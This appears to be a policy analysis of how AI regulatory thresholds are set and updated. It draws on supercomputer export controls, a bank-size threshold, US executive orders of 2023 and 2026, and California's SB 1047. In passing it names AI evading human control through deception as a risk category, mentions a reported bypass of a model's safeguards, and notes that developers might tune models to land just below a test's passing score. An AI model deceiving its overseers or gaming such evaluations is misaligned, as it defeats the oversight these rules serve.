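To amend a statute in California, a legislator introduces a bill, which normally has to wait 30 days before its first hearing. It goes through committees and a floor vote in each house, and the final text must be public for 72 hours before the last vote. The governor then has 12 days to sign or veto it, or 30 at the end of the session. Most new laws take effect on the following January 1, but an urgency measure, which needs a two-thirds vote, can take effect immediately.

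Under SB 53, the Department of Technology's first recommendations are due by January 1, 2027. A bill introduced that month to adopt a new threshold would normally take effect on January 1, 2028. Under California's formal procedures, an agency is therefore faster than the legislature by months rather than years.

Congress is slower. Both chambers must pass a federal bill in identical form, the Senate usually needs 60 of its 100 members to agree to end debate, and the president must sign the bill. Small technical changes rarely justify that effort on their own, so members often attach them to a bill that Congress passes every year, such as the defence authorisation bill. In the supercomputer case, Congress used the defence bill to put a number into law and to amend the rules around it.

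### Supercomputer limits in the 1990s

By 1992 the US government defined a supercomputer, for export purposes, as a machine capable of 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). The aim was to keep powerful computers away from foreign weapons programmes. MTOPS measures speed, whereas the training compute in AI laws is a total number of operations.

The limit soon needed to rise, and the Bureau of Export Administration, the part of the Commerce Department that handled export licences, raised it to 1,500 MTOPS in *Computers* (1994), a rule that took effect on the day it was published. The United States had wanted 2,000, but it coordinated its limits with Japan, the other main manufacturer. McLoughlin and Fergusson report in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (2006) that Japan would go no higher than 1,500.

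President Clinton announced the next change in October 1995, and the Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996) put it into force the following January. The new rules sorted countries into four tiers. Exporters needed a licence to sell a computer above 7,000 MTOPS to a civilian buyer in the third tier, which included Russia, China, India and Pakistan, or one above 2,000 MTOPS to a military buyer there. The bureau expected 7,000-MTOPS machines to be widely available within two years and designed the policy to last 18 to 24 months.

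Both rules were exempt from notice and comment because export controls count as a military or foreign affairs function. Their timelines are therefore close to the fastest an agency can achieve, and a domestic rule on AI models might not get the same exemption.

### Congress adds a number and a wait

In November 1997, after American computers had turned up at a nuclear weapons laboratory in Russia and a military research institute in China, Congress set its own threshold in the annual defence authorisation act. The act, which now appears in the notes to the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense*, required exporters to notify the Commerce Department before selling any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to a tier 3 country. If any of several agencies objected within 10 days, the sale needed a licence.

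The president could change the 2,000 figure without a new statute, but first had to send Congress a report. The report had to cover whether other countries already sold such computers, every potential military use of them, and the effect of those uses on national security. The new level could take effect only after a waiting period, originally 180 days.

After the 1997 act, there were two thresholds, the bureau's licence limit and Congress's notification level. The bureau was due to revise the licence limits by early 1998 under its own schedule. The act didn't stop the administration from raising them, but the administration announced no change until July 1999, when it chose 12,300 MTOPS for civilian buyers and 6,500 for military ones. A House committee spent part of that time investigating technology transfers to China, which may have made officials cautious.

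The administration also promised in July 1999 to review the limits every six months, and it then acted much faster. The table shows the number of days between each announcement and when the new tier 3 limits took effect. The dates come from a March rule in the Federal Register (2000), from *High Performance Computers* (2002), a chapter of a Commerce Department report, and from notices the department posted with a White House letter (2006).

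| Announced | Licence limit for civilian buyers (MTOPS) | In force after | Notification level (MTOPS) | In force after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February 1, 2000 | 20,000 | 38 days | 12,500 | 195 days |
| August 3, 2000 | 28,000 | 71 days | 28,000 | 207 days |
| January 10, 2001 | 85,000 | 9 days | 85,000 | 69 days |

The licence limits depended only on how quickly the bureau could publish a rule, which took nine days in January 2001, just before Clinton left office. Changes to the notification levels also had to wait for Congress. In October 2000 Congress cut that wait from 180 days to 60, which accounts for most of the improvement in the last row. According to the opening statement at a U.S. Senate hearing on the proposal, computer exporters supported it, but it worried national security officials.

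The 180-day wait undermined the way officials chose the threshold, because they relied on forecasts that covered only six months. The August 2000 report used industry forecasts that 26,000-MTOPS computers would be widely available in early 2001, and the administration set the level slightly higher, at 28,000. By the time that level took effect in late February 2001, the forecast period had ended and Clinton had already announced an increase to 85,000.

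### What the auditors found

In December 2000 the General Accounting Office (GAO) concluded that the whole system was ineffective. It reported in *Export Controls* (2000) that people could get around the limits by linking cheap, unrestricted computers into a cluster. Clusters built from readily available parts had already reached about 70,000 MTOPS, two and a half times the new limit. A Commerce advisory committee had reported this figure in May 1999, but the president's two reports in 2000 did not mention it.

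GAO also found that the reports didn't meet the standard Congress had set. Congress had made every change wait so that it could check the reasons for it. The law required the reports to cover every potential military use, but the August report covered only 22 of the 172 known uses for computers of up to 28,000 MTOPS, and it didn't assess how any of them would affect national security. The Defense Department agency responsible for that part told GAO that it lacked the resources for its own study and had relied on one from 1998.

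The next two increases had similar problems. GAO's *Export Controls* (2001) found that the rise to 85,000 MTOPS was inadequately justified, and GAO's *Export Controls* (2002) called for more thorough analysis after President George W. Bush raised the licence limit to 190,000. An agency that updates a threshold quickly may not analyse the change thoroughly enough.

### The metric fails

Replacing MTOPS itself took the longest. McLoughlin and Fergusson recount that a study for the Commerce and Defense departments had concluded by the end of 1995 that MTOPS was a poor basis for export controls. By late 2000, GAO had reported that government experts and the computer industry agreed it was outdated and invalid. The government kept using it until April 2006.

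*Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security (formerly the Bureau of Export Administration), describes two flaws in the previous formula. The previous formula counted simple operations that cheap consumer chips could do very quickly, so it overstated their scientific performance by up to a factor of two. It also gave similar scores to clusters of ordinary processors and to vector supercomputers, specialised machines that were much better at some military work.

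The replacement counts only high-precision arithmetic, in trillions of operations per second, and multiplies the total by 0.9 for vector processors and 0.3 for others. The new limit was 0.75. A cluster of ordinary processors with a peak of 2 trillion operations per second scores 0.6, below the limit, while a vector machine with half that peak scores 0.9 and needs a licence.

Part of the delay was technical. Experts had been proposing alternatives since at least 1999, from counting processors to measuring memory and connections. The bureau found that each was hard to define or needed even more confidential data from manufacturers.

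Congress was also partly responsible. In January 2001 Clinton said that no meaningful standard remained and supported ending the controls, but he kept them because the 1997 act required them. In May 2003 the House of Representatives voted 217 to 207 against repealing that act's provisions.

The agencies also moved slowly. In 2000, Commerce and Defense rejected GAO's recommendation of an expert panel, saying they were already studying the question, but they couldn't document any study when GAO asked. GAO later marked the recommendation as implemented. A new formula was chosen in a 2004 assessment.

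In April 2005, the United States proposed the new limit to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 40 countries that coordinate their export controls, and the group agreed that December. The president reported it to Congress on February 3, 2006, and the rule took effect on April 24. The 1997 act let the president set a new "composite theoretical performance level", which was the quantity that MTOPS measured. McLoughlin and Fergusson therefore thought that a different unit might need approval from Congress. The White House instead reported the new limit under the existing power, and no new statute followed. The formal process took a year, including 60 days for Congress, after about nine years of deciding what to propose.

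Updating remained slow under the new metric. The Wassenaar countries agreed in December 2009 to raise the limit, but the president did not report to Congress until February 2011, according to the rule that the compliance firm Visual Compliance reprinted as *Export Controls for High Performance Computers*. The bureau also acknowledged in 2006 that it had "repeatedly overlooked" a 500-MTOPS figure in its rules on processing licence applications while the main limits rose.

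### The $50 billion bank threshold

The Dodd-Frank Act, which became law in July 2010, shows what can happen when a threshold is set mainly in statute. It applied stricter supervision to bank holding companies with at least $50 billion in assets and did not adjust that figure for inflation or growth. If a council of regulators recommended it, the Federal Reserve could raise the threshold for some requirements, such as plans for winding up a failed bank. It could not do so for the core capital rules, and the threshold stayed at $50 billion.

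Regulators saw the problem fairly early. In May 2014 Daniel Tarullo, who led the Federal Reserve's work on bank supervision, suggested raising the threshold, perhaps to $100 billion. Congress raised it to $250 billion four years later, in a law that President Trump signed on May 24, 2018. The bill became law only six months after it was introduced. Most of the delay came before that, when members of Congress had fought over Dodd-Frank since it passed and had no agreement on reopening it.

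The 2018 law freed banks with less than $100 billion in assets from the stricter standards immediately and those with between $100 billion and $250 billion after 18 months, but it let the Federal Reserve reimpose the standards on banks in the second group at any time. In 2019 the Federal Reserve chose a lighter version for most of that group. Silicon Valley Bank, which had a little over $200 billion in assets, failed in March 2023, and the Federal Reserve's own review found that the lighter standards had impeded effective supervision.

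### Why permission to update is not enough

Delays in updating a threshold matter more for AI than they did for supercomputers. The licence limit for civilian buyers in tier 3 rose from 7,000 to 190,000 MTOPS between January 1996 and March 2002, or about 1.7-fold a year. Epoch AI's median projection for growth in the largest AI training runs is 4.6-fold a year. Over a 180-day wait, the first rate produces 1.3-fold growth and the second 2.1-fold.

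This favours delegation, though by less than a comparison of nine days with eight years suggests. An agency's main advantage is that it can start a revision without persuading a majority of legislators to reopen a law. Legislatures can act quickly once they have agreed to act. Congress amended its supercomputer provisions in 1998, 1999 and 2000. The 2018 banking bill took six months, and an agency that must go through notice and comment and two OIRA reviews could easily take longer.

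Agencies can also fail to start. They may lack the staff for the analysis, as the Defense Department did, or find the subject politically awkward. A change of administration can end the work. The Commerce Department proposed a rule under President Biden's AI order in 2024 and never finished it.

Thresholds also tend to move in the direction someone is lobbying for. Computer exporters repeatedly urged the Commerce Department to take faster machines into account, and each of its main revisions raised the licence limits. Banks wanted a higher threshold too. The supercomputer record is good evidence that an agency can raise a threshold quickly, but no evidence that it would lower one. If better training methods required a lower compute threshold, the companies it would newly cover would resist, and no industry would have a similar interest in pushing for the change.

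A legislature can make inaction harder by setting dates for review, as the FRONTIER Act would, and by requiring the agency to publish its reasons when it leaves the threshold unchanged. The supercomputer case suggests that a schedule helps. The Clinton administration announced no increases between October 1995 and July 1999, but after it promised reviews every six months, it announced three in 18 months. Those reviews, however, kept raising a limit expressed in a unit that a government study had described as a poor one in 1995. For a compute threshold too, the power to change the metric may matter more than the ability to update the number quickly.

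## The 2023 and 2026 executive orders: definitions left to agencies

President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) set a placeholder threshold of 10^26 operations and told the Commerce Department to write the lasting definition, with power over both the metric and the number. Commerce had not finished when President Trump revoked the order 15 months later. In June 2026 Trump signed an order that leaves still more to an agency. It sets no numerical threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) uses a classified test to decide which models it covers.

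### The description and the placeholders

Biden's order described its target in words before it gave any numbers. A "dual-use foundation model" was one that:

- had learned from broad data, generally by self-supervision (finding patterns in raw data without human labels)
- had at least tens of billions of parameters
- worked across a wide range of contexts
- performed very well at tasks that pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health, or could easily be modified to do so

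The order gave three examples of such tasks: helping non-experts make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities automatically, and evading human control through deception. A model with the underlying ability met the definition even if it had safeguards, such as refusing every request about weapons.

No developer could apply this description with much confidence, especially before training. Section 4.2(b) therefore told the Secretary of Commerce to define a "set of technical conditions" and to update them "as needed on a regular basis", after consulting the secretaries of State, Defense and Energy and the Director of National Intelligence. Until then, the reporting duties applied to:

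- any model trained with more than 10^26 operations
- any model trained mainly on biological sequence data with more than 10^23 operations
- any computing cluster in a single data centre with connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations per second

The cluster test measured speed, so that the government would learn about the machines as well as the models. At its theoretical maximum, a cluster that just met the test could reach the model threshold in:

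10^26 / 10^20 = 10^6 seconds ≈ 11.6 days

Real training runs use perhaps 40% of a cluster's maximum speed, so the run would take about a month. Such a cluster would have needed roughly 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, the leading AI chip at the time.

The placeholders didn't always match the description. Training a biological model with 7 billion parameters on 2.5 trillion tokens would take about 1.05 × 10^23 operations, just above the biological threshold. The model would not have the "tens of billions" of parameters in the description, and DNA sequences are hardly broad data. Yet the placeholder applied to "any model" above the threshold, so the developer would apparently have had to report. In practice, coverage depended on the numerical thresholds, and the description mainly explained their purpose.

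### Borrowing power from the Defense Production Act

A president can't impose reporting duties on private companies without authority from Congress. Biden used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to ensure that American industry can supply the military. Section 705 lets the president obtain information from companies "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise", including for studies of whether industry can support national defence. Wilfully refusing to provide it is a crime. A 2012 order had already delegated the president's power to the Commerce Department, which had delegated it to its Bureau of Industry and Security, which also ran the supercomputer controls.

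Relying on section 705 let the administration start without waiting for Congress, but it meant the definition could only trigger reporting requirements. The bureau could require a developer to describe its training plans, its security and the results of its safety tests, but not to run a particular test, fix a problem or delay a release. A mistake in the definition would therefore have led a company to file unnecessary reports or left the government without some information.

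The bureau also had to connect its questions to national defence. In its 2024 proposal, it argued that makers of aircraft, missile launchers and satellites were building AI into their products, so the government needed to know which models existed, whether they were reliable and how well their developers protected them. It added that adversaries might use the same models to develop weapons. The argument is reasonable, but it extends a law about industrial capacity a long way towards general AI safety.

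### What Commerce did with the power

The 2023 order gave Commerce 90 days to start collecting reports. On January 26, 2024, 88 days after Biden signed it, the bureau sent a mandatory survey to companies it had identified as developing large models or planning to. The bureau proposed a permanent system on September 11, more than ten months after the order, when it published *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024) in the Federal Register. It took comments for 30 days.

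The proposal kept the main threshold and made most of its changes to the cluster test.

| Condition | Placeholder in the 2023 order | Proposal of September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Models in general | More than 10^26 operations | The same |
| Models trained mainly on biological sequences | More than 10^23 operations | Left to a separate survey |
| Speed of a cluster | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20, "without sparsity" |
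| Connections within a cluster | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Location of a cluster | A single data centre | No condition |

Some of the most useful changes concerned how to count operations. Chip makers often advertise a speed that assumes the chip can skip multiplications by zero, a technique called sparsity. This assumption doubles the figure for an H100. A cluster of 60,000 H100s would reach about 1.2 × 10^20 operations per second with sparsity but only 6 × 10^19 without it. Under the placeholder, its owner could reasonably have wondered which figure to use, and the bureau chose the figure without sparsity.

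The bureau also specified that multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third counts as two operations. If this counted as one, a training run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations would be counted as 6 × 10^25 and fall below the threshold. Legislators rarely have the time or knowledge to settle such details, and this one made the definition clearer without changing the number. But the bureau gave no rule for adding separate runs together. It defined training to include later stages such as fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, yet attached the duty to a "training run" above 10^26. California's SB 53 later closed that gap by counting the developer's later modifications.

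Companies above a threshold would have had to report every quarter, including on any training run planned for the next six months, and answer the bureau's follow-up questions within 30 days. The bureau expected this to take 5,000 hours a year for all the companies combined. It thought between zero and 15 companies were above the thresholds, because 10^26 operations was still more than "all or virtually all models in use" had needed.

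The bureau also expected to update the thresholds as technology advanced, and suggested that this might limit how many more companies had to report. That implies raising the number, as the bureau's predecessor had done with supercomputers. The bureau did not discuss in the proposal lowering 10^26 as training became more efficient. Because it wanted to write the number into the regulation, each change would normally have required a new proposal and comment period.

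The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that generally opposes heavy regulation of technology, objected to the reliance on computing thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule* (Omaar, 2024). Commerce could have acted on this objection, since the order allowed any set of technical conditions, but it never issued a final rule.

### What disappeared with the order

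Trump revoked the 2023 order, along with many others, on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The comment period on the rule had closed 101 days earlier. AGORA still lists the rule as proposed.

The episode is weak evidence about whether agencies keep thresholds up to date. The placeholder was in force for less than 15 months, and for most of that time hardly any model came near it, so Commerce had little reason to hurry. The revocation does show that a placeholder's durability depends on where it is written. A placeholder in a statute stays in force if the agency does nothing, but Biden's existed only in an executive order and ended when the order was revoked. The Defense Production Act was unaffected, but it doesn't define an AI model or direct anyone to collect reports about one.

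The 1997 act required presidents to keep the supercomputer controls even if they wanted to end them. No similar act required them to keep Biden's reporting system, which made it easier to end.

Even a finished rule might not have lasted. In January 2025 Commerce issued a separate export rule that covered the weights, or trained parameters, of some models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Commerce issued it under a different statute and without first proposing it. In May, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. A president may also choose not to use authority delegated by statute, although a clear duty to act gives courts and Congress a basis for holding the agency accountable.

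The 10^26 threshold has outlasted Biden's order, which offered it as a stopgap for an agency to replace. California legislators borrowed the figure for SB 1047 while the order was still in force, and it is now the threshold in three states' laws, where only legislatures can change it.

### A secret threshold

Trump's order followed the arrival of models that were unusually good at hacking. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that, because its Claude Mythos model had such strong cyber abilities, it would first share a preview with about 150 organisations working on cyber defence so they could fix vulnerabilities before attackers found them. Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026) reports that Trump rejected an early version of the order in May, hours before a planned signing ceremony, saying he didn't want to get in the way of America's lead over China.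 That version asked developers to give the government access to their models for 90 days before release, while the order he signed on June 2 asks for up to 30 days.

*Executive Order 14409* (2026) gave officials 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and to determine the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA director makes that determination after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser and others. Officials share the assessments with developers and researchers "as appropriate".

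They also had to design a voluntary framework with developers. The framework lets a developer ask the government whether a model in development is covered, give it access to a covered model before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and help choose which partners get early access. The order bars the use of this section to create a mandatory licence or permit.

The test in Trump's order is narrower than the description in Biden's, which named weapons, hacking and the evasion of human control as examples of serious risk. Trump's test measures only hacking, so it would not cover a model that could help design a pathogen but was mediocre at breaking into computers. The test is also open-ended, because the NSA can change it, the passing score or both without publishing anything.

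### What was finished by August, and what the public knows

The 60 days ended on August 1, 2026. Two days later, a White House official said the voluntary framework had been ready by the deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Axios reported no similar statement about the NSA's benchmark. The benchmark and threshold are classified, so the public would not have seen either. The White House also withheld the framework, which is unclassified. The official said that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone".

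Officials went through the framework with companies on August 4. OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft were among them (Forlini, *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, 2026). What is publicly known comes mostly from people briefed on such meetings, who told Axios that the framework defines a covered model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art capabilities and poses a national security risk. Axios' *Scoop: Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) adds that the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". One source later told Axios that the definition amounts to the government telling companies "you know what I mean" (*Scoop: Trump AI framework lacks public incident reporting guidelines*, 2026).

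If these accounts are right, the framework has changed the scope of the order in at least two ways. One is that the framework leaves out open models, which anyone can download and run, while the order makes no exception for them. An open model can be as good at hacking as a closed one, and its developer can't withdraw it once people have copied it. There are arguments for the exclusion, but the White House has not had to make them in public.

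The other change concerns how long a model stays covered. A model that can break into a hospital's network in 2026 will still meet an absolute cyber threshold in 2028, but by then it will no longer count as "state-of-the-art", which is a relative standard. Anyone trying to determine which kind of threshold the government has chosen must rely on second-hand descriptions.

The framework remained unpublished through the autumn. In September, Trump and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on how the companies run themselves, covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed which models the framework covers as a question without a public answer.

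### The case for a classified capability test

Testing for hacking ability directly measures what alarmed the government about Mythos. Many models trained with more than 10^26 operations probably pose little threat to networks, while a small distilled model might. A good test would distinguish between them, and its scores would reflect any improvement in training methods.

The test also has weaknesses. A model's score depends on the tools it has, how many attempts it gets and how long it can work on each problem. An evaluator who gives the model an hour may miss what a determined attacker could get out of it in a week. The developer may also improve the model after the test. These are reasons to repeat the test, which an agency can do more easily than a legislature.

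The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy* describes classified benchmarking as a shift from public discussion of AI safety to operational assessment for national security. The NSA is well suited to that work because it employs some of the government's best hackers and knows about vulnerabilities that aren't public.

The case for secrecy is strong for the test questions but weaker for the passing score. A published hacking test would soon end up in training data and inflate later scores, and one based on real vulnerabilities could teach attackers how to exploit them. A developer that knew the exact passing score might tune a model to land just below it, the same problem that critics see in compute thresholds. But the NSA could describe the level in words, such as the ability to break into a well-defended network without human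 help, while revealing little.

There is almost no reason to keep the procedure secret. Companies need to know whom to contact, how long a review takes and who will see their model, and none of this would help a hacker. Schools similarly publish the syllabus and the pass mark but keep the exam paper secret.

### Objections about notice and accountability

Developers plan releases months ahead, so they need to know early whether the government will want to review a model, but the order restricts who can find out. A critic in *Trump signs executive order for AI testing* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, objects that most staff at AI companies have no security clearance and argues that they and the public have a right to know how the system works. Even the unclassified part is hard to use. Axios reported that companies could not scan or photograph the framework at the August meeting and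 were essentially relying on memory.

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework, while companies not invited to the August meetings were not told what it said. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private*, reports critics' warning that the government may be deciding who gets a head start in the AI race. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, makes a similar point about developers of open models, most of whom did not see the framework. The harm to smaller companies may be modest for now, since Axios' sources expected the framework to leave out many companies with less advanced systems, but a company that hasn't read the definition can't confirm that it is excluded.

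Secrecy also makes mistakes harder to find. Federal auditors could find the gaps in the supercomputer reports because Congress had required the president to put his reasons in writing. Trump's order requires no report to Congress on how the NSA chose its threshold, and it creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government in court. Members of Congress and auditors with clearances could still ask to see the benchmark, but they would have to take the initiative.

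The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) raises a different concern, that the scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow, or the review is too short to find the problems. A classified definition makes it hard for outsiders to check whether the criteria are too narrow.

### Whether the label is voluntary

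Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, argued that the voluntary part begins only after the NSA has classified a model. "You can decline the program. You can't decline the label," he wrote in a post quoted by Breaking Defense. He is right about the order's text, but the NSA usually needs the developer's cooperation to get and test a model before release, so a company that declines to take part will probably avoid the label until the model is public.

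The 2026 order attaches no duties or penalties to the label. Just Security notes that the order also cites no statute that would support mandatory licensing, and predicts that courts would quickly block an attempt to impose licensing without statutory authority. Biden's order was more coercive on paper because it required companies to answer Commerce's questions.

Events in June made the scheme look less voluntary. On June 12, ten days after Trump signed the order, Commerce applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the company had to withdraw them from public use. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited the release of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request and waited until July for approval to launch it more widely. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, also by Conner, argues that the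 first case served as an implicit threat in the second. That is plausible, though OpenAI described its decision as part of its ongoing engagement with the government.

None of this depended on the definition of a covered frontier model, since the NSA's threshold wasn't due until August. According to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, the action against Anthropic followed a report from Amazon about a way around the model's safeguards, and rested on no formal test or agreed threshold. This favours the order in one respect, because even a secret threshold is better than none if it makes officials treat similar models alike. But it also means that participation is voluntary only under this order. The government has other powers over a company that declines, and a label from the NSA would give it a reason to use them.

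### What a developer could know in advance

The developer of the trillion-parameter model in the first section could have estimated before training whether Biden's order would cover it. That calculation doesn't help under Trump's order, because coverage depends on how well the model hacks, which may change a great deal during reinforcement learning in the last months of development.

| | 2023 order | 2026 order |
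|---|---|---|
| Before training | The developer can estimate whether the model will be covered | The developer can only guess |
| After training | The developer's own records give the answer | The developer must ask, and learns the result "as appropriate" |
| When the threshold changes | The 2024 proposal would have put changes through public comment | The order requires no public notice |
| If the model is covered | The developer must report to Commerce | The developer may offer access for up to 30 days |

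Companies benefit from being able to ask the government whether a specific model is covered, because under Biden's order they had to interpret the counting rules themselves. But the answer is likely to come late. Officials reportedly encouraged companies to share models as close as possible to public release, when a developer has already made most of its plans. David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, argued that cutting the review from 90 days to 30 would let companies comply without delaying releases. A company can avoid a delay only if it assumes from the start that its model will be covered and leaves a month for the review.

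The leading companies can probably make that assumption safely, since they know when they are building one of the most capable models in the world. A company slightly behind them can't, because its next model might or might not be covered. If the NSA lowers the threshold, one of the company's existing models could also become covered without the company hearing about it.

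## California's SB 1047: an adjustable compute threshold and a fixed cost floor

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have let a state agency change the compute threshold every year but not the $100 million cost floor. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, so no agency used the power. Legislators had rewritten the definition several times that year, and each rewrite changed which models an agency could have brought under the bill.

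Scott Wiener, a state senator from San Francisco, introduced SB 1047, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024). It would have required developers to take reasonable care that a covered model did not cause or materially enable a "critical harm", such as mass casualties from a biological weapon or at least $500 million in damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to write a safety protocol, protect the model from theft and make sure it could shut the model down. Developers would therefore have needed to know in advance whether a model would be covered.

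### From "similar performance" to a cost floor

The May 2024 text covered any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, the figure in President Biden's 2023 order. It also covered any model trained with enough compute to reasonably expect "similar or greater performance" on common benchmarks compared with a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024. The California Legislature's June 5 text shows this wording as deleted.

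The words "in 2024" fixed the level of performance, so as training methods improved, smaller and smaller models would have reached it and become covered. Without those words, the comparison would have been with whatever 10^26 operations could achieve at the time, and only unusually efficient small models would have qualified. The fixed comparison may have been an accident. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for an April hearing, the drafters had meant to remove some of this language, and Wiener had agreed to delete "in 2024". The words were still in the bill in May.

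Critics worried that the performance test would eventually cover small models, according to MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*. Wiener responded in June by deleting the test and adding a cost condition, so the bill then covered only models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million to train.

Replacing "or" with "and" shifted the definition from preventing underinclusion to preventing overinclusion. Under the May text, a developer could not avoid coverage by matching a large model with less compute. The June text removed that provision, which was the only way to cover an efficient model below 10^26 operations, and excluded any model that became cheap to train, however much compute it used.

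Supporters had used the $100 million figure before it became a condition. A campaign page, *What does SB 1047 do and why is it needed?*, described the earlier text as covering models above 10^26 operations, and others with similar capabilities, that "would cost over $100,000,000 to train". The figure described 2024 prices, but the June amendment made it a legal test for every later year, when prices would be different.

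The next change came from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, whose *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), dated June 18, proposed that a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, reset the compute thresholds starting in 2027. Under the earlier text, the division could only issue guidance on how to tell whether a model was covered. The table follows the definition for models trained from scratch.

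| Version | Covered models | Who could change the compute threshold |
|---|---|---|
| May 16 | More than 10^26 operations, or similar performance to a 2024 model of that size | The legislature |
| June 5 | More than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million | The legislature |
| July 3 | The same until 2027, then the division's number and more than $100 million | The Frontier Model Division, supervised by a five-member board |
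| Final | The same until 2027, then the agency's number and more than $100 million | The Government Operations Agency, with the approval of a nine-member board |

The committee also abolished the "limited duty exemption," which in earlier versions covered a developer that could give reasonable assurance that its model had no hazardous capability. Business groups complained that developers had to judge this before training, when there was nothing to test. The committee agreed that this made no sense, but it removed the exemption instead of moving it to after training. From then on, whether a model was covered depended only on the thresholds, even if the model was harmless.

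### How the final definition would have worked

The final text gave the thresholds to the Government Operations Agency, an existing part of the state's executive branch. The definition would have changed over time as follows:

- Before January 1, 2027, a model trained from scratch was covered if it used more than 10^26 operations and the compute cost more than $100 million.
- On and after that date, the agency's own number would replace 10^26. The agency had to issue its first regulation by then and another every year.
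- If the agency missed the first deadline, the original definition would continue until it adopted a regulation.

Because of the last provision, the law would still have had a threshold if the agency had done nothing, though an outdated one. Unlike Biden's placeholder, this threshold would have been in a statute.

The agency could raise or lower the compute threshold. It had to set a number that reflected technological developments, the scientific literature and widely accepted standards, and to target models that posed a "significant risk" of critical harm. It also had to consider how much compute had gone into models already identified as dangerous, similar thresholds in federal rules, and the views of academics, industry, open-source developers and government bodies.

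Inside Global Tech, a blog of the law firm Covington, likened this to the Commerce Department's discretion under the 2023 order. But the California agency's power was narrower because it could change only the quantity of compute, not the metric.

No new threshold could take effect until the Board of Frontier Models approved it. The governor would have appointed five of the board's nine members, subject to state Senate confirmation: one from the open-source community, one from the AI industry, and one expert each in weapons of mass destruction, AI safety and the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. The speaker of the Assembly would have appointed two academics, and the Senate Rules Committee the other two members. Members could not have a financial interest in a company the board regulated or take instructions from anyone. But whoever appointed them could remove them at will, which would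 have made their independence hard to maintain.

The bill had separate thresholds for fine-tuning (training an existing model further on new data), which divided responsibility between the original developer and the company that modified its model. A company that fine-tuned a covered model with at least 3 × 10^25 operations, at a cost of more than $10 million, would have become the developer of a new covered model. The June 5 text had set the compute threshold at 25% of the compute used to train the original model, so the threshold would have risen automatically as models grew. Later texts replaced that percentage with a fixed number that the regulator could change from 2027.

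The Assembly committee doubted that 3 × 10^25 was the right threshold. It cited leaked and possibly unreliable specifications suggesting that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI's own guidance indicated that fine-tuning on about 200,000 tokens could start to change a model's behaviour. The first figure is 65 million times the second. Under that threshold, an original developer would have remained responsible for versions that other people had substantially altered. The committee wanted the regulator to revise the threshold as evidence accumulated about how much fine-tuning makes a safe model unsafe.

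The $10 million cost floor, which legislators added in August, also seems to have created a gap. The bill counted a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3 × 10^25 operations as a "covered model derivative" only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Read literally, that provision made a copy fine-tuned for $50,000 neither a new covered model nor a derivative. This was probably a drafting mistake, but the agency could not have corrected it, because it could change only the compute numbers.

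### What falling prices do to a cost floor

In July 2024 the law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) described 10^26 operations and $100 million as similar thresholds, because a training run of that size cost about that much. At that price, one dollar buys 10^18 operations. Now suppose that the price of compute falls by 30% a year. After three years, the same run costs:

$100 million × 0.7^3 = $34.3 million

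A model trained with 10^26 operations would no longer be covered, and the agency could do nothing about it. To be covered, a model had to pass both tests, so the smallest amount of compute that could bring it into the class was:

the larger of T and F / p

T is the agency's compute threshold, F is the cost floor and p is the price per operation. After three years p is 3.43 × 10^-19 dollars, so a model reaches the cost floor at F / p, or about 2.9 × 10^26 operations. The law covers no model below that level, even if the agency sets T at 10^26, 10^25 or 10^20. If the agency sets T at 10^27, the effective threshold rises to 10^27 operations.

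| Years after mid-2024 | Cost of 10^26 operations | Operations that cost $100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | $100 million | 1.0 × 10^26 |
| 1 | $70 million | 1.4 × 10^26 |
| 2 | $49 million | 2.0 × 10^26 |
| 3 | $34 million | 2.9 × 10^26 |
| 5 | $17 million | 5.9 × 10^26 |

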